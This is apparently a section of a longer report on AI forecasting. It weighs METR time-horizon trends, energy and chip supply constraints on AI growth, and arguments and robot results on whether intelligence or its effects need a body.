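A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

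In January METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

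In METR's January data, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. METR's current values differ somewhat because it corrected a statistical mistake in March. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, models would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in 11 months at the fastest January rate and in just over two years at the slowest. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fast rate will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will already account for a sizeable share of the compute budget.

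METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for the model came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is below the estimate for Opus 4.5.

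Doublings of the time horizon may also not all be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easier range, and the horizon still rose from 60 to 320 minutes in the nine months between that model and Opus 4.5, doubling about every four months.

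In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to any use of human time as a measure of difficulty. One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones. The specification runs to 3,000 words, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. A job can take that long because it is hard or because it has many fiddly cases, and these need not be equally difficult for an AI.

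### Work that a computer can't check

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the results. Training works best on tasks like these, so METR's time horizons mostly cover the part of software work where the complexity brake has the least effect. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and rarely penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people.

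METR accepts much of this argument. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also covers fields beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the levels were very different. If another kind of work has a time horizon a tenth as long as software's, and both double every four months, it stays about 13 months behind. The lag grows if that kind of work improves more slowly.

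In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported new METR tests relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many human programmers would also fail to design an evaluation that METR would want to use, but a system that is to replace AI researchers has to pass tests like this.

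An earlier METR experiment measured research ability by how much it costs to produce an improvement. It used a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 improvements, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people spend roughly $2,500 on a 1% gain, and most of their time goes into ideas that fail. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

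AI models perform worse in records of their use inside AI companies than they do on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own employees' use of AI. He found that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, and somebody who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast.

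If the rest of the gap only reflected a late start, it would not matter much, since a 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply, so the gap was widening. We would expect this if a complexity brake still slowed poorly specified work, but a few months of data can't establish that it does. Employees choose what to hand over to AI, and if they hand over harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. AI with a short horizon can also still be useful to the people who direct it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly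 because of AI.

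## The argument that energy will run short

Engineers have trained AI systems without much of the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought they would need, but training takes a great deal of computation, and therefore electricity. Critics have drawn two arguments from this. The first is that computers may use so much more energy than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, to do the same work that a machine more intelligent than a person would need an impossible amount of power. The second is that even if such a machine needs only a realistic amount of power, companies may not get enough power stations, chips and memory in time.

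If the efficiency argument is right, energy caps AI progress for as long as people build AI from today's kind of chip, whereas slow growth in the energy supply would only delay or slow that progress. The efficiency argument appeals to forecasters because they could use it without knowing how the AI will work. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) points out that if energy is a major constraint on thinking, it limits what anyone can claim about future artificial minds.

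### Simulating a brain

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from today's chips would need far more electricity than any country can generate. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons and took more than eight hours to get through one second of brain activity. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up in three steps:

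1. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times as many as the simulation, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts (GW), or 2.7 billion watts.
2. They put a real brain's consumption at 12 watts and calculate that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient as the computer.
3. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, so they multiply by 30,000 to make it keep up. The brain is then 2.7 × 10¹³ times as efficient.

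The power a superintelligence needs is then

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

where E(brain) is 12 watts, f is the efficiency gap of 2.7 × 10¹³, G is the number of people the machine has to match together, and s is how many times better than them it must be. They set s at 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. To surpass one person by this margin, the machine would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all eight billion people combined, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output.

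The second step seems to contain an error, since 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed figure. After correction, the machine that surpasses one person would still need about 200 times US generating capacity, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

A much bigger weakness is the assumption that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of a brain. A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers almost instantly on a tiny battery, but simulating the physics of every transistor inside it could take a large computer hours to get the same answer. Simulating a device can therefore take far more computation and energy than doing what the device does.

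Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but they argue that it must perform the same amount of computation. They estimate that leaving out precise biological detail might make it 1,000 times as efficient, which they say would not solve the problem. But this saving would reduce the power needed by the machine that surpasses one person to slightly less than US generating capacity, or to about a fifth of it with the slip corrected. That would still be an absurd amount for one machine, but another thousandfold saving would reduce it to about 240 megawatts, which a single large data centre can use. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much biological detail intelligence requires, which nobody has measured.

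Carlsmith, whose estimates of the brain's computing power Cotra used, thinks that matching the brain's abilities requires far less computing power than the full simulation. To run at the speed of a real brain, the simulation would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second, some 400 million times his estimate of 10¹⁵. He mainly counts the signals that cells send each other, because what happens inside a cell can affect a task only if it changes those signals. Stiefel and Coggan reply that a neuron's internal chemistry also processes information, so a highly simplified model of a neuron is not enough. Carlsmith admits that the science is far from settled, but he gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second, which is about a four-hundredth of what the simulation would use.

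### The physical minimum

Physics sets a lower limit on some of the energy that a computer uses. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer erases bits whenever it discards information that it can't reconstruct, for example when it adds two numbers and keeps only the sum.

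At that energy per erasure, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or about 10¹⁹ with multiplier circuits of the current design. The simulation that Stiefel and Coggan start from would need about 60 times the higher figure. Either the brain computes in some way that erases very few bits, or the simulation includes a lot of computation that thinking doesn't require. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that Landauer's limit helps counter the view that matching the brain takes very detailed biophysical simulation. The limit doesn't disprove that view, because the brain's operations need not resemble a computer's.

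Writers on AI also disagree about how close the brain is to the limit. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that, for its size, the brain is within about a factor of ten of it. He argues that the brain needs more energy than Landauer's minimum for several reasons. A highly reliable switch needs around 50 times as much energy, signals lose energy along the brain's wiring, and each of the more precise synapses (the connections between neurons) needs around 100,000 charged particles to multiply two values accurately. He estimates that the wiring needs up to about 1 watt and the synapses between 0.1 and 1 watt, compared with the roughly 10 watts he thinks the brain uses.

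A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that all of this extra energy use comes from engineering, not physics. A device could recover most of the energy it uses to store a bit. Moving a bit need not take any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Digital circuits could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for a synapse.

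Cannell replied in the comments that he had meant the limits for conventional computers. A reversible computer, which recovers energy instead of erasing bits, could do better, but he doubts anyone will build a practical one soon. His reply concedes most of the point about physics. Specialists whom Open Philanthropy consulted also thought the brain was far from Landauer's limit. In its *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, and in its *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

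Even if Cannell is right, his view doesn't support Stiefel and Coggan's argument. He estimates that a graphics processor with roughly the brain's computing power uses about 300 watts, 30 times as much as the brain. Stiefel and Coggan's efficiency gap is almost a trillion times larger. If the brain is close to the practical limit of efficiency, chips can't become much more efficient than brains. That would slow an intelligence explosion that relied on better hardware, but it wouldn't keep AI from reaching human level.

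### What the power of 1.5 billion brains could run

The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is enough for 1.5 billion human brains at 20 watts each. A program running on chips may need a very different amount of power from a brain, so the number of artificial minds those data centres could run may also be very different.

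The table shows how much the answer depends on the computation one mind requires. It assumes Nvidia H100 chips, which perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draw 1.7 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. It also assumes that electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for data centres.

| FLOP per second for one mind | Power for one mind | Electricity per hour | Minds on 30 GW |
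|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 17 watts | 0.15 cents | 1.8 billion |
| 10¹⁵ (his best guess) | 1.7 kilowatts | 15 cents | 18 million |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 170 kilowatts | $15 | 180,000 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to fall short) | 1.7 GW | $150,000 | 18 |
| Stiefel and Coggan's simulation | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts | $28 billion | about 1/10,000 |

If running an AI took 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the electricity alone would cost as much as many workers earn. Energy costs could then keep AI from meeting a standard that includes price, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, without keeping it from meeting one based only on ability.

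The table does not account for memory. Cannell points out that a network the size of the brain would not fit on one graphics processor. About 1,000 processors of the 2021 generation could hold it, and they could run about 1,000 copies at once. Running a single mind might therefore take a large cluster of machines, but running 999 more would require few additional resources.

Existing AI systems are better evidence about energy efficiency than brain simulations. Epoch AI reports that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. A one-kilowatt oven uses as much energy in that time as a brain uses in about eight minutes, so a chatbot answering a question that would take a person an hour may already use less energy than the person's brain. Stiefel and Coggan do not count success in limited domains, such as writing text, as evidence of human-level intelligence. Their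 objection was stronger in 2023, before general-purpose models could complete software jobs that take experts many hours.

Training uses much more energy than answering a question. The cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a capacity of 27 megawatts and ran for 72 days, so it used up to 47 gigawatt-hours, which is about what 8,000 human brains use in 32 years. But a model only has to be trained once for all its copies, whereas every person has to learn separately.

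*Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* claims that AI is already reaching a limit, with energy use growing exponentially for very small gains. But the energy needed for a given task has been falling fast. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy used per prompt to its Gemini model 33-fold in one year. Total consumption keeps rising because people use the savings to run more AI.

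### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

The supply argument is about how quickly companies can build. In 2024 the compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, which would lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an analysis from that year, estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

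| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It calculated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from the cluster that trained Llama. The new run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that efficiency, and training would last three times as long. The power needed would therefore rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

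The worst chip shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and in high-bandwidth memory, which was nearly sold out until 2026. Much of the growth in production of this memory came from diverting capacity from ordinary memory chips, and that source will eventually run out.

The supply of data leaves room for much larger training runs. The indexed web holds around 30 times as much text as the largest known training set. Because developers are supposed to enlarge the model and the data in proportion, 30 times the data allows a model 30 times larger, and so 30 × 30 = 900 times the compute. Images, video and text written by AI could raise this limit further.

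Latency, the time that signals and calculations take, limits how much training developers can do in a year, however many chips they buy. Training is a long series of updates, each of which has to wait for the one before, and larger models take longer per update. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond some point this barely helps.

The main problem with power was the wait for transmission lines and grid connections, which can delay a large training run even when its owner could easily pay for the electricity. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power infrastructure for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines took about ten, and new power plants waited five years on average to connect to the US grid.

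### Power, chips and memory since then

Epoch AI later became more optimistic about power, arguing in December 2025 that it was less of a bottleneck than people think. Its report *AI in 2030* concludes that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing through 2030, but still lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown.

By September 2026, the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had been doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or growing 2.3-fold a year. AI hardware also becomes about 40% more efficient each year, so computing capacity at the largest site should grow about 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds almost exactly that rate, with the record for computing capacity doubling every seven months. This is slower than the fourfold growth of 2024. Grok 4's training run in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.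 Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 400 times as much, by the end of 2030 takes threefold growth a year, so the latest growth rate would be enough if it lasted.

Growth in AI computing will not last without a lot more electricity. Epoch AI's April 2025 extrapolation, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projects that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will use 2 million chips and 9 GW of power. Works in Progress cites a projection of 100 GW for all AI computing worldwide in 2030 if capacity keeps growing at its 2025 rate. Anthropic expects the US AI sector alone to need at least 50 GW by 2028, though it is lobbying for faster construction of the power plants it wants to use. The starting point for such projections is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put US capacity at 5 GW and assumed this was half of the world's total, which implies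 10 GW worldwide, a third of the later figure of 30 GW.

The most serious shortage in the United States is of grid connections. Before a large data centre or power plant can connect, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of electricity (Works in Progress). CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, and that big cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. Fortune reported in September 2026 that new data centres may have to wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

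AI developers may lose little by accepting an interruptible connection. A data centre that shuts down for 100 hours a year loses just over 1% of its running time, and it may not need to shut down completely. S&P Global reports that an Nvidia system cut power consumption by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work.

Companies can also avoid the grid queue by generating electricity on site. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls this the most viable way to build 5 GW clusters in the United States within five years. Elon Musk's xAI rented portable gas generators for its data centre in Memphis. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) discusses gas turbines, engines and fuel cells as replacements for the grid. But according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, large turbines take two to four years to arrive and large transformers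 one to three. These waits are shorter than the worst grid queues, but would still be long for a company that expected AGI in 2028.

Chips may now be a tighter constraint than power. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November. Better use of chips has helped the capacity to run AI agents grow faster than computing capacity. Over one year, the former grew 4.6-fold and the latter 2.6-fold.

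For a while, the leading companies can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, rising from a quarter to all of it in two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Chip supply is therefore more likely to slow growth towards the end of the decade than to stop it next year.

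### Which dates a shortage would move

How much a shortage of power or chips would delay human-level AI depends on how much computation it takes. If it takes a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, Epoch AI's assumptions for 2030 imply that a single run would need about 30 GW, as much as all AI data centres had at the end of 2025. That much power would be very hard to arrange, but if methods became three times as efficient in a year, the run would need only 10 GW. A developer that needed ten times the computing capacity of the largest existing site would have to wait about two years if the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months. For forecasts of this kind, energy shortages would cause a delay of a few years at most.

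Energy matters much more for Cotra's larger anchors. They assume the methods of 2020, so if methods improved threefold a year, the anchors would fall about 59,000-fold by 2030. Her medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, would then need about 15 GW, which is conceivable. The long-horizon anchor, 10³⁷ FLOP, would need about 5,000 GW, more than four times the generating capacity of the United States. If that anchor is right, there won't be enough energy until methods or chips become several hundred times better. A 500-fold improvement from methods alone would take just under six years at the threefold rate, or more than twenty at Cotra's original, slower rate.

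Forecasts that AI will replace most workers also depend on the energy needed to run it. If a mind takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and works around the clock, it covers the hours of about four workers. Replacing a billion workers would then take about 400 GW with H100 chips, or about 75 GW by 2030 if efficiency kept improving by 40% a year. That is less than the 100 GW projected for that year. If a mind takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the 2030 requirement would be 7,500 GW, over six times US generating capacity. In that case, electricity would hardly restrict the first human-level system, which would need only 170 kilowatts, but it could delay the automation of most jobs by many years.

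## The argument that intelligence or its effects need a body

People draw different conclusions from the fact that AI systems in data centres have no bodies. Some think general intelligence can't develop without a body, which would limit any system that learns only from text, however much power and computation it gets. Others think AGI has to include physical work, so it will arrive only when robots are good enough. A third group accepts that AI could reach human level without a body but expects that waiting for laboratories and factories would then delay its effects by years.

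### Whether a mind can develop without a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that lacking a body limits how intelligent AI can become in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers were then trying to write down what people know as facts and rules. Dreyfus objected that most of this knowledge is skill rather than a list of facts. People recognise a chair partly because they have bodies that get tired and bend at the knee, so they see it as something to sit on. A programmer who tried to write this down would need facts about knees and floors, and then rules for deciding which facts matter in each situation. Dreyfus thought people don't need such rules because their bodily needs make some things matter to them and let them ignore the rest.

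Language models learn without such rules, so only the part of the argument about bodies and needs still applies.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for giving AI a body and basic physical skills before trying to make it reason. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and react to their surroundings, and very little time to add language and reasoning. He therefore expected reasoning to be fairly simple for a machine that already had the physical skills. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) still uses two terms he defined in 1991. A robot is situated if it responds to the here and now of the world instead of to an abstract description. It is embodied if it has a body and its actions immediately affect what it senses. A talking robot face that reacts to the person in front of it is situated but hardly embodied, and a program that finds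 the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither.

Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, drew a different lesson from the same history. He observed that computers can fairly easily play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, but can hardly match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Evolution has refined our senses and muscles for hundreds of millions of years, so we don't notice how difficult it is to perceive and move. If reasoning is the easier part for a machine, we should expect machines to reason at a human level before they can tidy a room, and to do it without a body, although writers often cite the paradox in support of embodiment.

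In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks concedes that language models became proficient at language without any experience of the world outside it, which almost nobody had expected. Such models now also complete long software jobs and prove difficult theorems. A defender of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models have inherited what people learned through their bodies. This may well be true, but it doesn't support a later date for human-level AI, because the text already exists and the next model can learn from it without a body.

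Software can also give models some of what a body provides. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is responding to the current state of a computer, so it is arguably situated in Brooks's sense.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the most influential current version of the argument. He thinks text captures little of the world. A small child takes in an enormous amount of data through its eyes and, long before it can read, learns that unsupported objects fall. LeCun wants AI to use video and other sensory data to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. A system could do this without a body, so his argument is about the kind of data and the method of learning. If he is right, AGI requires a research breakthrough, and nobody knows how long that would take.

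Models trained partly on video already help to control robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that works with a second model, which generates images of what the scene should look like a moment later. The second model started as an image generator trained on web data, and the company trained it further on data that included first-person videos. An image can show how to grip a fridge handle, which the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out. Brooks is sceptical of much of the work on "world models". Some companies want to learn them from video games, and he points out that the games' code already contains a model of the space and a physics engine.

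General-purpose models do much worse at controlling a body than at writing code. *CAPEX* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated kitchen robot, with 20 attempts at each task. The model put a mug under a coffee machine three times, moved an object from the counter to a cabinet twice, and never moved one from a drawer to the counter. With a method that adapts the model's reasoning to its experience, the successes rose to 6, 12 and 13 respectively. The robot was the same both times, so much of the difficulty came from the model having no way to learn from experience, and a body alone would not have given it one.

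*RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) reports that, in a different simulated test, Astra succeeded at 66.7% of tasks that involved picking up an object and placing it somewhere. A much smaller model that learned from Astra's attempts improved from 0% to 62.2% on these tasks. Astra calculates the geometry of the robot's arm from public specifications before moving it, whereas a person would learn to use the arm through practice. With this method, Astra succeeded at only 8.3% of tasks that need two arms.

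### Whether robots can learn manual work

If AGI has to include physical work, it won't arrive until software can do the mental work and robots can do the physical work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave cheap, capable robots only a 60% chance of arriving by 2043. The need for robots may be one reason AI Impacts' respondents put the automation of every occupation as late as 2098.

Brooks expects robots to take a long time. Companies such as Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands, but Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. In his view, machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and prepare those signals. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000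 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and they detect slipping and vibration as well as pressure.

He also thinks the companies are trying to teach their systems the wrong thing. The systems learn which movement to make for each set of sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

Brooks's most striking evidence comes from a Swedish laboratory that studies touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and needed about four times as long. But she had learned the task with a sense of touch and then suddenly lost it. A reader of the essay pointed out that a robot that never had one might learn to use other signals. The woman also still managed to light the match, in about half a minute. That is too slow for a factory worker but may be acceptable for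 a machine that works all night, though Brooks told another reader that speed was not his point. He gives a better example in his reply to a third reader, where he says that without touch nobody can reach into a pocket they can't see and pull out the right object.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots mainly need better control, not better hands, because people can do skilled work with crude tools. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. This is convincing for much manual work, but it doesn't show that a hook is enough for every job, and some definitions of AGI require the ability to do nearly all jobs.

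Unlike many sceptics, Brooks gives dates. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, lists these among the predictions still open:

| Robot | Brooks's prediction |
|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 ("I hope!") |
| Gets around almost any US home, expensive product | no earlier than 2030 |
| The same, affordable product | no earlier than 2035 |
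| Seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | no earlier than 2048 |

He now fears that the dates for home robots were too early, because nobody has demonstrated one that copes with real clutter and steps, even in a laboratory. More recently, he predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain dangerous. They balance by pumping energy into their legs, and a robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much, so he advises people to stay three metres away.

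Brooks's doubts deserve attention because he has built robots for decades, and one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But slow progress cannot refute a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. His current company also makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.

### Robot results in 2025 and 2026

The most informative results come from *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), although the company tested its own model. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Most robot data comes from people operating robots by remote control, which is slow and expensive. Xiaomi instead had people do everyday tasks with hand-held grippers, and collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings. The model in the first row of this table used 20,000 of those hours:

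| Model and test | Success rate | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's model, four tidying tasks in unfamiliar rooms | 75%, or 79% for a larger version | 20,000 hours with grippers, then part of a 10,000-hour set made mostly with robots |
| Xiaomi's model, four new tasks such as loading laundry and refilling a printer | 75% | 36 more hours for all four tasks |
| π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, on the same new tasks | 40% | the same 36 hours, after its own earlier training |
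| Xiaomi's model, unfamiliar combinations of steps in a simulated kitchen | 32% | 100 demonstrations of each training task, after its earlier training |

The model refilled a printer, which requires handling loose sheets of paper, in 70% of trials after about ten hours of examples. It used camera images and data on the robot's own position. This is some evidence against Brooks's view that robots can't become dexterous by watching, but the robot had simple grippers and did not have to find anything by touch. Each new task had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

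More data helped. In the unfamiliar rooms, the model succeeded 26% of the time without the gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours of them, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. If each further doubling added six percentage points, as the last one did, the model would reach 95% at about 200,000 hours, only twice what Xiaomi has already collected. It would probably need more, because the gains are shrinking. Even at 95%, the robot would fail one time in twenty and still need somebody nearby.

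A person who is awake for 16 hours a day lives through 20,000 hours in about three and a half years. The model was therefore trained on roughly as many hours of experience as a small child has had, and all of the recordings were of handling objects. The child is still far more versatile. Either the recordings lack something important, which Brooks believes is touch, or the child learns much more from each hour, as LeCun would expect.

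Other papers report similar results. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 64 of 100 trials of simple tabletop tasks such as stacking bowls. *DexArena* (2026) splits long tasks for dexterous hands into stages and tests each stage separately. The best system's success rate averaged 61.4% per stage. If failures at different stages were independent, it would complete a three-stage task about 23% of the time.

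Physical Intelligence claims more for its newer model, π0.7. Ai and colleagues report that it can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never done laundry, about as well as expert operators did on their first try at folding one with that robot by remote control. Because the experts controlled the same machine, the comparison separates the model's ability from the limits of the hardware. The model matched people who were new to that robot, and anything that even practised operators can't do with it is a hardware problem.

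Binder doubts that robots would lag far behind an AI that could do every remote job. Engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, and such an AI could use the same skills to control a machine. The argument depends on the AI being able to do literally every remote job, since operating a robot from a distance is itself one. An AI that could do nearly all office work could still be as clumsy as GPT-6 Astra at kitchen tasks.

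Even then, the AI could help develop better robots. Suppose that AI can do all cognitive work in 2032 and that human engineers would need until 2044 to build robots for the remaining manual jobs. If AI makes that work go three times as fast, the robots arrive in 2036, so including physical work in the definition of AGI adds four years instead of twelve. The actual speedup would depend on how much of the work consists of waiting for physical tests.

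### Experiments of fixed length

Suppose a laboratory is developing a coating for ships and needs 20 rounds of testing. In each round, researchers spend four weeks analysing results and designing the next version, which must then sit in salt water for eight weeks. The project takes 20 × 12 = 240 weeks, or about four years and seven months.

Now an AI does the researchers' part 100 times as fast. Each round takes 8.04 weeks, and the project takes 161 weeks, or just over three years. The general formula is

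speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

where p is the share of the time that people spent thinking and k is how many times faster the AI thinks. Here p is one third and k is 100, so the speed-up is 1.49. Even an infinitely fast thinker could not get beyond 1.5.

A better thinker can save much more time by needing fewer rounds. If the laboratory tested ten versions at once and learned enough to finish after five rounds, the project would take 40 weeks, a sixth of the original time. But it would need room for ten times as many samples per round, and people or robots to look after them. Some questions can't be split up this way. Researchers who want to know whether a drug is safe after five years of use have to wait five years, unless they find an earlier sign that predicts the result.

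A forecast of superhuman AI research is therefore not yet a forecast of cures or new materials, which would come later. How much later depends on how long the experiments in each field take and how many of them good reasoning can replace.

### Robots that build robots

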